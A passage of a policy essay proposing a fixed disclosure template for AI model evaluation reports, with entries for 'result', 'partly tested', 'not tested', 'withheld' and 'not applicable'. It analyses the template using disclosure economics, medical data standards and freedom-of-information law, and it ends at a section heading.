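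Several other forms require people to say when information is missing or a step was not taken. Safety data sheets, which list a chemical's hazards, must mark the headings for which the manufacturer has no information. PRISMA 2020, the reporting guideline for systematic reviews, asks authors to say so if they did not register their review.

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tells researchers reporting a clinical trial to describe the funder's role in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting, and to say so if the funder had no direct involvement. In one of its two examples, the funders had no role; in the other, the drug company Merck Sharp and Dohme took part in everything from study design to writing. Without this requirement, the researchers could have left out this information in both cases. The guideline also asks researchers who cannot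 share their data to explain why.

A simpler alternative is to agree on what a blank means. Some American measures of health-care quality use a data model that does this. According to the eCQI Resource Center's *negationRationale*, the model treats a missing record as a sign that the action did not happen, and has a separate field for why someone did not do what was expected. A template could likewise treat every blank as "not tested".

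Letting developers leave a row empty when they haven't run a test would save some writing, but a developer could then hide a bad result the same way, and readers would wrongly conclude that nobody had run the test. It would also be hard to hold the developer responsible for the readers' mistake, because the developer would have made no statement.

### Five entries, with one for each case

The form permits five entries: "result", "partly tested", "not tested", "withheld" and "not applicable". To choose one, the developer answers the following questions in order and stops at the first one that determines the entry.

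1. Does some property of the model rule out the harm in this row? If so, the entry is "not applicable".
2. Has anyone, to the developer's knowledge, begun an evaluation of this model for this row? If not, the entry is "not tested".
3. Is there any outcome that the developer or evaluator has not published? If so, the entry is "withheld".
4. Did the evaluations finish and cover the whole row? If so, the entry is "result". If not, it is "partly tested".

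The order of the questions matters most for "withheld". Suppose a developer runs two studies of manipulation, publishes the reassuring one and withholds the other. Because question 3 comes before question 4, it has to answer "withheld" even though it has a result to report. It can still publish the reassuring study under that entry. If the order were reversed, the developer could report the reassuring result without disclosing that it had withheld any others.

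A test of a previous model does not count under question 2. The developer writes "not tested" and can cite the earlier result as its reason for not repeating the test. If a test is still running on publication day, the developer writes "partly tested", because there is no outcome to withhold yet. Question 4 works only if the list defines what each row covers, which is another reason to keep the rows narrow.

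| Entry | What it means | What the developer must add |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Evaluations covered the row, and all their outcomes are public | The test and score, exact model version, elicitation, and threshold for concern |
| Partly tested | Evaluations have not finished or covered only part of the row | The same details, plus what is missing, why, and when to expect it |
| Not tested | Nobody ran an evaluation | The reason, and whether the developer refused anyone access |
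| Withheld | An evaluation has an outcome that is not public | The ground, who decided, and who has seen the result |
| Not applicable | The harm cannot arise from this model | The property of the model that rules it out |

GRI also allows companies to omit information for only four reasons: it is not applicable, the law prohibits disclosure, it is confidential, or it is unavailable or incomplete. Each reason requires its own specific explanation. Companies must always report a few basic facts, such as the period the report covers. A template should likewise always require the model's name and version.

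HL7's *DataAbsentReason* (2019) lists 15 codes for why a value is missing. One is "unknown", for a value that should exist but that nobody knows. Hospitals need this code because they often receive records from elsewhere. A template that developers fill in about their own models should not offer it, because they could easily use it to avoid saying whether a test took place.

### What counts as a result

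A test that finds nothing worrying still has a result. Solbrig, an HL7 contributor, makes this point for medicine in *Draft Recommendation for Item 2*, which says that codes for missing values should not be used for negative or indeterminate findings. If a laboratory looks for bacteria and none grow, the result is "no growth". Similarly, a developer whose model changed nobody's mind in a manipulation study should report zero as the result.

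Each result must include a small selection of the details in STREAM. The test's name and the score show what was tested and how the model performed. The model version matters because developers keep training a model while they test it. Without a description of the elicitation, a reader cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or a half-hearted attempt to elicit its best performance.

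The threshold is the score that would have caused concern, and the developer should set it before the test. METR's framework gives a measurable threshold for AI research, which a model reaches if it can complete, half of the time, realistic machine-learning projects that take human experts at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work. For harmful manipulation, the framework contains only a note that somebody should define a measurable level. A developer without a threshold can still report its manipulation score, but it has to write "no threshold set" so that readers do not assume "no concern" came from comparing the score with a threshold.

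The table would be unwieldy if developers had to put all this in it. GRI solves this problem with an index that lists each disclosure, its location and any reason for omitting it. The template can be a similar index at the front of a long model report, with a line or two in each row and a page number for the rest.

### Unfinished tests and tests that never began

CDISC's data standard uses the same status for a test that never started and one that stopped partway. CISMeF's *CDISC SDTM Not Done Terminology*, an entry in a French hospital's catalogue of medical terms, gives CDISC's definition of "not done": an examination "that has either not been initiated or completed." This does little harm when a patient misses half of a blood test, but in AI testing it would let a developer stop an evaluation after some alarming early scores and record it as if it had never started. The answer "partly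 tested" is meant to prevent this, and the row must include the scores up to that point.

GRI is stricter about incomplete information. A company must say which part is missing, explain why, and describe what it is doing to obtain the rest and how long that should take. The template's requirements for "partly tested" closely follow this rule.

Most of the information in a "not tested" answer is in the reason given for it. A domain can go untested because no good test exists, because time ran out, because the developer thought the danger was remote or because an earlier test made another seem unnecessary. The reasons are often mundane. CISMeF's *Performed Observation Result Value Null Flavor Reason* lists examples from medical research such as a lost sample, broken equipment and a fire drill that made somebody forget to ask. A template should accept answers like "we ran out of time", or developers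 will invent reasons that sound more impressive.

The form should also require a reason for each "NOT DONE" entry. Clinical data has a field for this, but companies do not always have a reason to enter. In 2023, a user on the forum of Pinnacle 21, whose software checks trial data, described study forms that record a reason when a patient misses a whole assessment but not when a single test is missing. The user was told that the next version of the software would no longer flag "NOT DONE" entries without a reason. That is sensible if nobody recorded the reason at the time. But an AI developer fills in one form per model, rather than one per patient, and can ask its own staff why an evaluation was not done.

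The form should ask developers whether they refused anyone access to test a domain, because they are unlikely to volunteer this. HL7 distinguishes between "not asked" and "asked but declined". For an AI model, a domain may have gone untested because no outside evaluator asked to test it, or because one asked and the developer refused. Both would appear on the form as "not tested", but a regulator would want to follow up the refusal much sooner. If an outside evaluator fills in the form, it should say whether it asked for access and did not get it.

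### Withheld and not applicable

HL7 uses the code "masked" for a result that exists but is not available for reasons such as security or privacy. An older release of HL7's list warns that using the code may itself breach confidentiality by revealing that there is something to hide, but adds that the code is sometimes necessary so that people with a right to the information know to ask for it. A "withheld" entry on a public form serves the same purpose.

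GRI separates legal prohibitions on collecting or publishing information from confidentiality constraints, where the company itself considers the information confidential. The template should keep these apart in the "ground" field, because a lawyer can check whether the law forbids disclosure, while a company could reverse its own decision to keep something confidential. GRI asks for the specific prohibition or constraint in each case, and warns that frequent appeals to confidentiality make a report less credible and less useful.

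The name of the person or body that decided to withhold the result matters because the developer may have stopped an outside evaluator from publishing it. The last field records who has seen the result, which distinguishes a result that a government institute has examined from one that has never left the company.

"Not applicable" is the entry most open to abuse because it can hide a gap. HL7 defines it as a case with no proper value, such as the date of a man's last menstrual period. GRI gives the example of a question about controlling shareholders when the organization is a foundation without shareholders. In both examples, a plain fact about the subject explains why the question does not apply.

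GRI also addresses the likely misuse of "not applicable" to cover for a missing policy. It expects every company to have a policy commitment to respect human rights. A company without one cannot answer "not applicable", but it can meet the requirement by stating that it has no such policy. In an earlier draft, GRI had proposed "not applicable" for policies and committees that did not exist, to make reporting consistent. The final version is better for readers because they can tell a company that doesn't need a policy from one that hasn't written it.

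The same distinction settles a difficult case in METR's framework, which places nuclear weapons outside its danger level because the material is hard to obtain. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about how much a model could help, and a chatbot can certainly answer questions about nuclear physics. Under the template, the row for nuclear weapons would read "not tested", with the difficulty of obtaining the material as the reason, so a reader who disagreed would know which claim to dispute.

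### A completed form

The form below is for the invented chatbot and adds some facts about what its developer did. A full list would have more rows, including one for other risks.

| Risk domain | Entry | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons: laboratory knowledge | Result | 50 of 120 questions correct; 12 graduate students averaged 71. Release version, web search on, safeguards off. Threshold, set in advance: 70. |
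| Cyberattack: single exercises | Result | 4 of 30 completed, in tests by an outside firm. Release version, standard hacking tools, three tries per exercise, safeguards off. Threshold, set in advance: 15. |
| Cyberattack: whole network | Not tested | No time before release. The outside firm asked for three more weeks of access, and the developer refused. |
| Automated AI research | Partly tested | 1 of 8 short projects completed. Release version, coding tools on, safeguards off. Threshold: half of all eight-hour projects. The 12 eight-hour projects have not begun, because the short ones overran; results due in March. |
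| Manipulation | Withheld | Study of 400 volunteers finished. Ground: the company considers it commercially confidential. Decided by the head of product. Nobody outside the company has seen the result. |
| Fake images of real people | Not applicable | The model produces only text and has no access to image tools. |

The developer could have covered the same material in one sentence of prose that was true in every part: "We tested the model's abilities in biology, cybersecurity and AI research, with help from outside experts, and no score reached our threshold for concern."

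The biology row gives the threshold and the students' average, which are almost the same. The model fell 20 questions short of the threshold, which is reassuring, but a reader who thinks a model half as good as a graduate student is already worrying can use the form to disagree with the developer. The safeguards were off, so refusals alone do not explain the low score.

A prose report would have merged the two cyberattack rows under the word "cybersecurity." Separate rows show that the developer's evidence covers only small exercises. They also show that the outside experts wanted to run the more important test and were refused, although the developer's mention of these experts makes the testing sound thorough.

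The row on AI research would perhaps be the easiest to misread if it were written as prose. No score reached the threshold, but the threshold concerns eight-hour projects and the developer has not run any. Putting these two facts side by side makes it clear that the model has not yet had a chance to reach the threshold. The date in March also gives outsiders a reason to follow up.

Manipulation does not appear in the prose version. A reader of the form learns that a fairly large study exists and that a product manager decided to keep it private for reasons unrelated to public safety. The reader does not learn whether the model manipulated anyone, but a journalist or regulator would know which document to request and the job title of the person to ask.

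The row on fake images is the least interesting, and the developer would have had no reason to mention the subject in a prose report. The row is useful because anyone with access to the chatbot can check the claim by asking for a picture. If the developer later connects the model to an image generator, the entry will no longer be true, and the developer will have to run a test or write "not tested".

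## What a reader can infer from silence and from a required statement

In 1981, two economists each argued that a sensible buyer assumes the worst when a seller leaves something out, so the seller has no reason to hide anything. If AI developers and their readers behaved this way, a template would be unnecessary, because readers would already assume the worst about manipulation if a report did not mention it.

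### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. The seller may be vague or silent about how many apples a box holds but may not lie. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know the seller knows the number. If the seller says "at least six", they conclude the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by saying "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, they conclude the box is empty.

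Suppose five developers run the same manipulation study, and 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of their respective volunteers give up a true belief. Readers know that every developer has a score. If all five kept quiet, readers would assume each had scored the average, 20%, so the developers with 0% and 10% would gain by publishing. The other three average 30%, so the developer with 20% publishes too. The last two average 35%, so the developer with 30% follows. Only the developer with 40% stays silent, and readers can work out its score anyway. Economists call this process unravelling.

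Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. The salesman could always reveal everything, so he conceals data only if the buyer then rates the product at least as highly as the full data would justify. The buyer's estimate is therefore never too low. A buyer who understands the salesman's motives is also right on average, and an estimate that is never too low can be right on average only if it is always correct. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

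Grossman's model supports a serious argument against the template. In his model, if lying is already illegal, laws that require a seller to disclose particular facts add nothing, because even a monopolist tells rational buyers the whole truth. On this view, a government should punish false statements in model reports and let developers choose what to cover.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Buyers must be able to check a statement easily, which rules out claims like "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", an example from Grossman. A statement of "no concern" in a model report is not much easier to check. Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model can also verify the claim "I have reported everything I know", and so can detect when the seller is hiding something. He suggests studying a case where the buyer cannot verify how much data the salesman has, but does not do so.

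He does analyse a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data. The salesman shows the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one shown. A developer with results in eight domains, whose readers will look at only three, would likewise publish the three most reassuring. A form with a required row for every domain removes that choice, provided that readers look at the whole form.

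### Readers who do not know whether a test took place

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without helping a competitor. One of his explanations is that shareholders do not know whether a manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and appear to have no news.

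The same thing happens if five developers that haven't run the manipulation study join the five in the example. Readers expect the untested models to score 20% on average, but can't tell which silent developers are hiding a score. The developers with 0%, 10% and 20% still publish. That leaves the five untested models and the two that scored 30% and 40%, with an expected average of about 24%. The developers with 30% and 40% would look worse if they published, so both stay silent and the unravelling stops.

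AI testing is much closer to Dye's case than to Grossman's. A seller can easily count apples, but a study of manipulation takes weeks and needs volunteers, so many developers may not have run one. Asking them is slow and often gets no useful answer. Staufer and colleagues wrote to the companies behind 30 AI agents and received substantive comments on only four of the agents.

### How much danger a missing result implies

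Suppose that 100 models come out in a year and 20 of them are dangerous in some domain. Developers test 70 of the models in that domain, choosing them without regard to how dangerous they are. The tests are accurate, but developers publish only the good results, and all of them.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested, result published | 0 | 56 | 56 |
| Tested, result dropped | 14 | 0 | 14 |
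| Not tested | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| All models | 20 | 80 | 100 |

If a report doesn't mention the domain, the reader knows that the model is one of the 44 in the middle two rows. All 20 dangerous models are in those rows, so the chance that this one is dangerous is 20/44, or about 45%. That is more than double the 20% chance for a model picked at random, but Grossman's buyers would be certain.

The figure depends heavily on how common testing is. If developers test a share *t* of models, the chance that a model is dangerous when its report is silent is 0.20/(1 − 0.80*t*). That is 33% when *t* is 50% and 71% when *t* is 90%. If developers test every model, a silent report means the model is certainly dangerous, and the unravelling argument holds again. A reader who has only the reports cannot work out *t*, and so has to guess how worried to be.

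Truthful forms would split the 44 silent models into two groups. Thirty would be marked "not tested". Six of those are dangerous, so the entry would imply a 20% chance of danger, the same as for a model the reader knows nothing about. The other 14, all dangerous, would be marked "withheld". Outsiders could also work out *t* by counting the "not tested" entries.

A "withheld" entry is weaker evidence of danger if developers also withhold good results, for instance because the test details are sensitive. If they withhold half of the good results, the withheld entries cover 28 safe models and 14 dangerous ones, so the chance that a model with this entry is dangerous is 0.14/0.42, or 33%. A reader is then less sure about a withheld result than under the first assumption, but can still tell that a result exists.

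These figures also assume that the tests are accurate. If the tests missed half of the dangerous models, seven dangerous models would pass and join the 56 safe ones with published results. A model with a good published result would then have an 11% chance of being dangerous instead of zero. For a model with no published result, the chance would be 35% instead of 45%, since fewer developers would have a bad result to withhold. A reporting form cannot correct inaccurate tests, which is one reason to require details of the test alongside the score.

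### What false entries do to the numbers

So far every developer has filled in the form honestly. Suppose instead that a share *q* of the developers with bad results write "not tested". The entry now covers the 30 models that nobody tested and 14*q* more that are all dangerous, so the chance of danger behind it is

(0.06 + 0.14*q*) / (0.30 + 0.14*q*).

| Share of bad results falsely entered as "not tested" | Chance of danger behind "not tested" |
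|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 25% | 28% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 100% | 45% |

If every developer with a bad result lies and writes "not tested", a reader can infer exactly what they could have inferred from silence, and the form has only added false statements to the record. But if only one in ten lies, a reader can still mostly trust "not tested".

Readers' suspicion alone will not stop developers from falsely writing "not tested". If no other developer lies, one with a bad result can reduce readers' estimate of the danger from 100% to 20% by writing "not tested" instead of "withheld". As more developers lie, readers trust "not tested" less, but even when all those with bad results lie, readers' estimate rises only to 45%. As long as readers treat "withheld" as a sure sign of danger, a developer that cares only about their opinion will always prefer to lie.

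Something else has to deter lying, and a "not tested" entry is informative only to the extent that it does. If a false entry brings in an extra $10 million in sales and has a 5% chance of discovery, the penalty has to exceed $200 million to make honesty the better choice. If the chance of discovery is 50%, the penalty has to exceed only $20 million. The penalty could be a fine, lost customers or the departure of staff who knew the truth. The chance of discovery depends on whether anyone can compare the entry with other records.

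A form that requires a statement helps in one respect because "not tested", unlike a blank, is a claim that others could disprove. The developer's own staff will usually know whether it is true.

### How people read silence in practice

The theory assumes that readers notice a gap and reason about the motives behind it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a simple game. Senders chose whether to disclose private information, and receivers then acted on what was or wasn't disclosed. The researchers also asked both sides what they believed, which helps to separate people who misjudged the silence from people who judged it correctly but didn't act accordingly.

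Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so silence was a sign of unfavourable information. Receivers' actions and stated beliefs suggested that many of them were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average.

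The five developers with manipulation scores show why trusting readers matter. If readers assume that silence means an average score of 20%, no matter who publishes, the two best developers publish and the unravelling stops there. The developer with 20% gains nothing by publishing, and those with 30% and 40% can hide their scores by staying silent, even though readers know that everyone ran the study.

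Receivers in the game had an easier task than readers of model reports, because the senders had information. A reader of a model report has to allow for the possibility that no result exists. Readers also get little feedback, because a developer that leaves out a bad result seldom publishes it later, so they rarely find out that they were too trusting. Specialists who read many reports may have learned to be suspicious, but most of them will have done so by thinking about developers' motives rather than by seeing what developers had left out.

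The next table compares two readers' estimates of the danger for the same 100 models. The sceptical reader makes the full calculation, while the trusting reader treats silence as no information.

| What happened | Sceptical reader, no form | Trusting reader, no form | Either reader, truthful form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ran a test | 45% | 20% | 20% |
| Developer dropped a bad result | 45% | 20% | 100% |

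An honest "not tested" changes the sceptic's mind more than the trusting reader's, because it removes a suspicion that only the sceptic had, that the developer is hiding something. It would also be useful to a third reader, who did not notice that the domain was missing and assumed that a safety report would mention any danger. That reader would be surprised to learn that the domain had not been tested.

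"Withheld" helps the trusting reader more, raising their estimate by 80 percentage points, compared with 55 for the sceptic. This assumes that both readers understand what the word implies. People who don't worry enough about silence may not worry enough about "withheld" either, especially if the reason given sounds respectable. The experiment was about silence, so it is only indirect evidence of how people would read a labelled entry.

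A column on VoxEU, an economics website, suggests that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". A template could do this with a one-line explanation beside each entry, such as "the developer has a result and has chosen not to publish it". This would probably help the general public more than it would help a regulator, who should already know what the entry means.

### Why a form could lead to less testing

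The main theoretical objection to the template is that it may lead developers to test less. In the model in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985), a seller that is allowed to withhold test results will test its product and disclose what it learns. It will decline to test only if disclosure is mandatory.

The figures from the example show how this can happen. Suppose a developer has not yet tested its model, has no special knowledge about it and wants readers to think it is as safe as possible. If it tests, there is an 80% chance of a good result, which lowers readers' estimate of the danger to zero. There is a 20% chance of a bad result, which the developer can withhold, leaving sceptical readers with an estimate of 45%. Readers' average estimate after testing is therefore 0.20 × 45%, or 9%. If the developer does not test, it has to stay silent and readers estimate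 45%, so it has a strong incentive to test.

If the form must be filled in truthfully, the developer can skip testing and write "not tested", and readers will estimate a 20% chance of danger. If it tests, there is an 80% chance that readers' estimate will be zero and a 20% chance that it will be 100%, because they take "withheld" to mean danger. The average estimate is also 20%.

| | Average estimate of danger if the developer tests | Estimate if it does not test |
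|---|---|---|
| Silence allowed | 9% | 45% |
| Truthful form | 20% | 20% |

When silence is allowed, readers suspect that a developer that reports nothing has something to hide, and a developer that has run no test can escape that suspicion only by testing. A required statement, answered honestly, clears it of the suspicion, which is fair to the developer but removes a reason to test. Testing takes money and time and no longer improves the developer's reputation on average, so a developer that thinks only of its reputation will write "not tested".

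This could leave everyone less safe. A developer that has seen a bad result can repair the model or add safeguards even if it never publishes the result, whereas a developer that has run no test may not know that anything needs repair. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, weigh these effects for firms that are not liable for the harm their products cause. If firms hold a fixed amount of information, mandatory disclosure is better because the information is valuable to consumers. But firms acquire more information when they can keep quiet about bad news, so voluntary disclosure could be better for society overall.

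The objection is weaker if many readers are trusting. Suppose they estimate a 20% chance of danger whenever a report is silent. Their estimate is then 20% if the developer does not test and averages 4% if it does. Testing lowers the estimate by an average of 16 points, compared with 36 when readers are sceptical, so allowing silence gives the developer less incentive to test. Experimental evidence suggests that many readers are trusting.

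Developers also test for reasons unrelated to reports, such as finding faults before their customers do. It is uncertain how far this reduces the problem, since one of Reuel and colleagues' interviewees doubted that companies test much without a commercial or legal reason. The incentive from published reports could matter a good deal for a domain such as manipulation, where a fault might never annoy a paying customer.

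Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, is more favourable to compulsory disclosure. In his model, voluntary disclosure makes people acquire too much information, because some of it only tells them an item's value sooner without increasing that value. He concludes that sellers should have to disclose what they find, while buyers may need the freedom to keep silent. A developer is in the position of a seller, so his result supports the template. But too much testing is not an obvious worry for dangerous AI capabilities, because a test that reveals a danger lets people prevent harm, including harm to people who never bought the product.

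If sellers and buyers know equally little before an investigation, mandatory disclosure leads to the best possible outcome. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that this no longer holds when owners already know more about their assets than buyers do, and that voluntary disclosure is then better under certain conditions. AI developers often have this kind of prior knowledge, since they have watched the model in training and may have tested its predecessor.

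Developers' prior knowledge also changes what a reader can infer from "not tested". Suppose that developers have hunches and test only half of the dangerous models but three quarters of the safe ones. They still test 70 out of 100, but ten of the 30 untested models are dangerous, so even a truthful "not tested" implies a 33% chance of danger. Readers who realise this will be suspicious of the entry, and their suspicion restores some of the incentive to test. If a developer has no hunch about its model, these readers will now put the chance of danger at 33% if it doesn't test and at 20% on average if it does.

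### Making it costly not to test

The most direct reply to the objection is to require testing as well as disclosure. If the law required a test for every row, a developer could not benefit from staying ignorant, and one that wrote "not tested" would be admitting that it had broken the rule. Readers would also know that every law-abiding developer had a result, as required for the unravelling argument to work. A developer with a good result would then want to publish it so that readers did not assume the result was bad.

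Compulsory testing also has costs. Requiring an expensive network attack test for a small chatbot with no access to tools, for example, would probably waste money.

A developer can also comply with a testing rule by picking an easy test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies sellers who can choose which information to generate about an asset. Simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate such a market, and a planner could make it more informative by raising the standard for certification. A rule that only required developers to test for manipulation might similarly produce many passes on easy tests. To prevent this, the rule would have to specify a minimum test, or at least who may choose the test.

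A less precise test may reveal more overall if more developers take it. *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) compares a certifier that wants profit with a regulator that wants transparency. The profit-seeking certifier prefers an arrangement like Dye's, in which some sellers have their goods tested, others remain uninformed and buyers learn only part of the truth. The regulator prefers a less precise test that more sellers take, because buyers learn more from wider testing and the unravelling that follows. In AI, this is an argument for a fairly cheap manipulation test that every developer can run, even if a few could afford a much better one.

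Where compulsory testing is impractical, governments and customers can attach a consequence to "not tested". Even a mild consequence can change the decision of the developer in the example. If a test costs the equivalent of three points of reputation, the developer loses 20 points by reporting "not tested" and an average of 23 by testing. A consequence worth more than three points would make testing the better choice. For example, a large customer could refuse to use an untested model for sensitive work, or a regulator could require the developer to run the test within six months.

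Attaching a consequence to a "not tested" entry also reduces what a developer gains by using that entry to hide a bad result. If the entry led to a mandatory test by an outside evaluator, the developer would gain only a delay by lying.

The pressure on a developer that leaves a risk domain untested should depend on the reason it gives in the template. A developer that could have run an established biology test and chose not to should face more pressure than one that found no credible test for manipulation. If both faced the same pressure, the second developer would have a strong incentive to run a poor test and report the score.

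## Stating that a result is withheld

Developers can have good grounds for a "withheld" entry, but most of these grounds justify hiding only part of a test.

### Grounds for secrecy

The most obvious reason to withhold a result is that a detail would help an attacker. Examples from McCaslin and colleagues include detailed information on how to acquire a chemical or biological weapon or carry out a critical part of an attack, and little-known facts about specific pathogens. Biosecurity specialists call these information hazards. They also worry about attention hazards, where a report contains no instructions but alerts malicious people to a method they had not considered.

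Test questions need protection for a different reason. Developers train models on text from the web, so a published question may end up in the training data of a later model. That model can then answer from memory, and its score would no longer measure its ability. Leaks can also happen inside a company. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a review in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report noted that some evaluations had leaked into training data.

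Protecting trade secrets is a reasonable ground for withholding how a company trains its models, but a much weaker one for withholding a safety result. In the invented form from earlier, the developer withheld its manipulation study as "commercially confidential". Learning that four in ten volunteers had given up a true belief would teach a competitor little about how to build a chatbot. The developer might lose customers if it published the figure, but the same is true of most bad safety results, and accepting that reason would let developers withhold all of them.

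Of the reasons for withholding a result, national security is the hardest for outsiders to assess. A government may classify a test because the test draws on secret knowledge of weapons, and the developer may then have no say in what it can publish. Readers can't check the reasoning, so they depend on the entry to name who made the decision. A decision to withhold a result for national security deserves more trust if a security agency made it than if a product manager did.

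| Ground | What it usually justifies hiding | What the developer can usually still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Help to attackers | Laboratory steps, hazardous questions, weaknesses not yet fixed | The type of test and the overall level of risk |
| Leaks into training data | Most questions and answers | The score and a sample question |
| Trade secrets | Training methods and data | The score and the threshold for concern |
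| National security | Whatever the government has classified | That a test took place, and which agency decided |

### Details, results and the fact of a test

A developer can keep back the details of a test, its result, or the fact that it took place. The template treats these differently.

If the invented developer reports that its model answered 50 of 120 biology questions correctly but keeps the questions secret, the entry is still "result", because the outcome is public and only details are withheld. The developer should mark what it left out, and can often do so quite precisely. McCaslin and colleagues give a sample test question with the pathogen's name removed. In the sample answer, they replace the missing text with a note that it was four steps of a protocol, about 600 words long. They also rank the question at the 54th percentile of the test for difficulty, so a reader can judge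 how demanding the test was without learning anything dangerous.

If the developer reveals that it ran a manipulation study but not what the study found, the entry is "withheld". It may still be able to publish its conclusion. In another sample passage from McCaslin and colleagues, a fictional developer reports that it assessed 12 chemical and biological threat scenarios, that it cannot describe them in detail because of information hazards, and that they did not warrant a higher risk category. This entry would also be "withheld", but readers would learn how much testing the developer had done and what it concluded. They would have to take its word for the conclusion.

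The template does not allow a developer to hide the fact that a test took place, since that would bring back the silent omission.

### Existing rules on what to publish

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information from biological tests by how widely a developer should share it. The Forum, an industry body, drew up the tiers in discussions with experts, and the tiers reflect its member companies' preliminary thinking.

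| Tier | Who may see it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, general methods, models tested, sample tasks, main findings, results on public benchmarks, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full descriptions of threats, detailed methods, detailed analysis of results, techniques for enhancing the model |
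| 3 | Those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency | Specific weaknesses of the model, training data, private datasets |

The first tier includes a model's accuracy on tests, the general level of risk before and after safeguards, and one example question from each benchmark with any hazardous parts removed. Some experts also wanted it to include enhancement techniques, because readers need to know them to interpret a score. The Forum placed these techniques in the second tier because there was no agreement, but it suggests that developers could publish how many hours they spent on them.

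The tiers are recommendations, and they include no duty to tell the public about information in the lower tiers. A developer could move an alarming finding from the first tier to the third and publish a report that looks complete. The tiers would help a developer decide what to withhold, but the developer would still need something like the template to disclose that decision.

Under STREAM's stricter rule, a developer loses no points for omitting sensitive information if its report confirms that it shared that specific information with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party provides an attestation about it. The rule covers any detail the developer reasonably believes the public should not have, even if the standard does not flag it as sensitive. For example, if a developer cannot show how thoroughly it drew out a model's abilities without describing sensitive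 techniques, it should leave them out and include an outsider's statement that the work was rigorous.

This rule makes it harder for the developer to keep a result secret, because it has to find an outsider who will sign a statement. But McCaslin and colleagues do not specify what the attestation must cover. An outsider could attest only to having received the file, or to having read it and agreed with the developer's conclusion, which would give readers far more assurance. On the template, the attestation would belong beside the name of whoever has seen the result, and it should state whether they checked the conclusion as well as the reason for secrecy.

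The outsider may also think the developer has hidden too much. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes independent audits of AI companies, recommends sending such disagreements to arbitration until a standard-setting body exists to settle them. The company would publish a summary of the audit, which the auditor would attest is fair, and government bodies could receive a lightly redacted version.

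Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, developers of the largest AI models must explain any redactions in the documents that the law's transparency section makes them publish. The published version must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, and the developer must keep the unredacted information for five years. A developer may redact only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law.

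This is close to what the template requires for a "withheld" entry. The permitted grounds for redaction do not include embarrassment or the protection of test questions, although a developer could probably argue that its questions are trade secrets. The duty to describe a redaction applies only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so a developer that believes any description would be dangerous could say almost nothing. The redaction clause does not require anyone outside the company to read the full text, though keeping it for five years means it should still exist if an investigator asks for it.

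The clause applies to information that a developer removes from a document. A developer that never included a manipulation result has arguably redacted nothing and has nothing to explain. A form with a fixed row for manipulation would close this gap.

### The Vaughn index and the Glomar response

American freedom-of-information law has dealt with a similar problem for half a century. Federal agencies must release records on request unless an exemption applies, but requesters can hardly argue about whether one applies when they cannot see the records.

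Robert Vaughn, a law professor, asked for government evaluations of how federal agencies managed their staff. The government refused, claiming exemptions in general terms. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), a federal appeals court held that this was not enough and required an itemised index linking each withheld portion to the justification for withholding it. Agencies now routinely produce such an index, called a Vaughn index, when a requester sues. A typical entry gives the document's date, author and general subject, the exemption claimed and the reason it applies.

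The Glomar response takes its name from the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. A journalist, Harriet Phillippi, asked for records of the agency's efforts to keep the story out of the press. The CIA answered that it could neither confirm nor deny that such records existed. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), the same appeals court required the agency to explain publicly, in as much detail as possible, why it could not say. Courts have since accepted the response in cases where an exemption protects even the existence of the records.

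A "withheld" entry resembles one line of a Vaughn index, the list of withheld documents that a US agency gives a judge in a Freedom of Information Act case. In both, the writer confirms that something exists, identifies its subject and gives the ground for withholding it. The judge can inspect the documents in private and order their release, but nobody can overrule a developer that gives a poor reason unless a law or contract gives someone similar powers.

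A Glomar entry on the template would read "we neither confirm nor deny that we tested for manipulation". Readers would learn no more from it than from a silent omission. An agency that gave this response only when it had records would reveal that they exist, so it also has to give it when it has none. For the same reason, a developer that wanted to hide the existence of one biology test would have to replace "not tested" with the Glomar entry in that row for every model.

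Developers would rarely protect much by refusing to say whether they ran a test. Many have announced in their safety policies that they test for biological weapons, so an attacker would learn little from confirmation that they tested a particular model. Courts similarly reject an agency's Glomar response, a refusal to confirm or deny that records exist, once the agency has officially acknowledged that they do.

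Classified tests by a government may be an exception. The simplest way to handle them is to print the same sentence on every form: "This form does not cover tests that a government has classified." Because the sentence would appear whether or not such a test had taken place, it would neither confirm nor deny one, as in a Glomar response. The developer would still have to account for all other tests.

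### How recent reports mark their redactions

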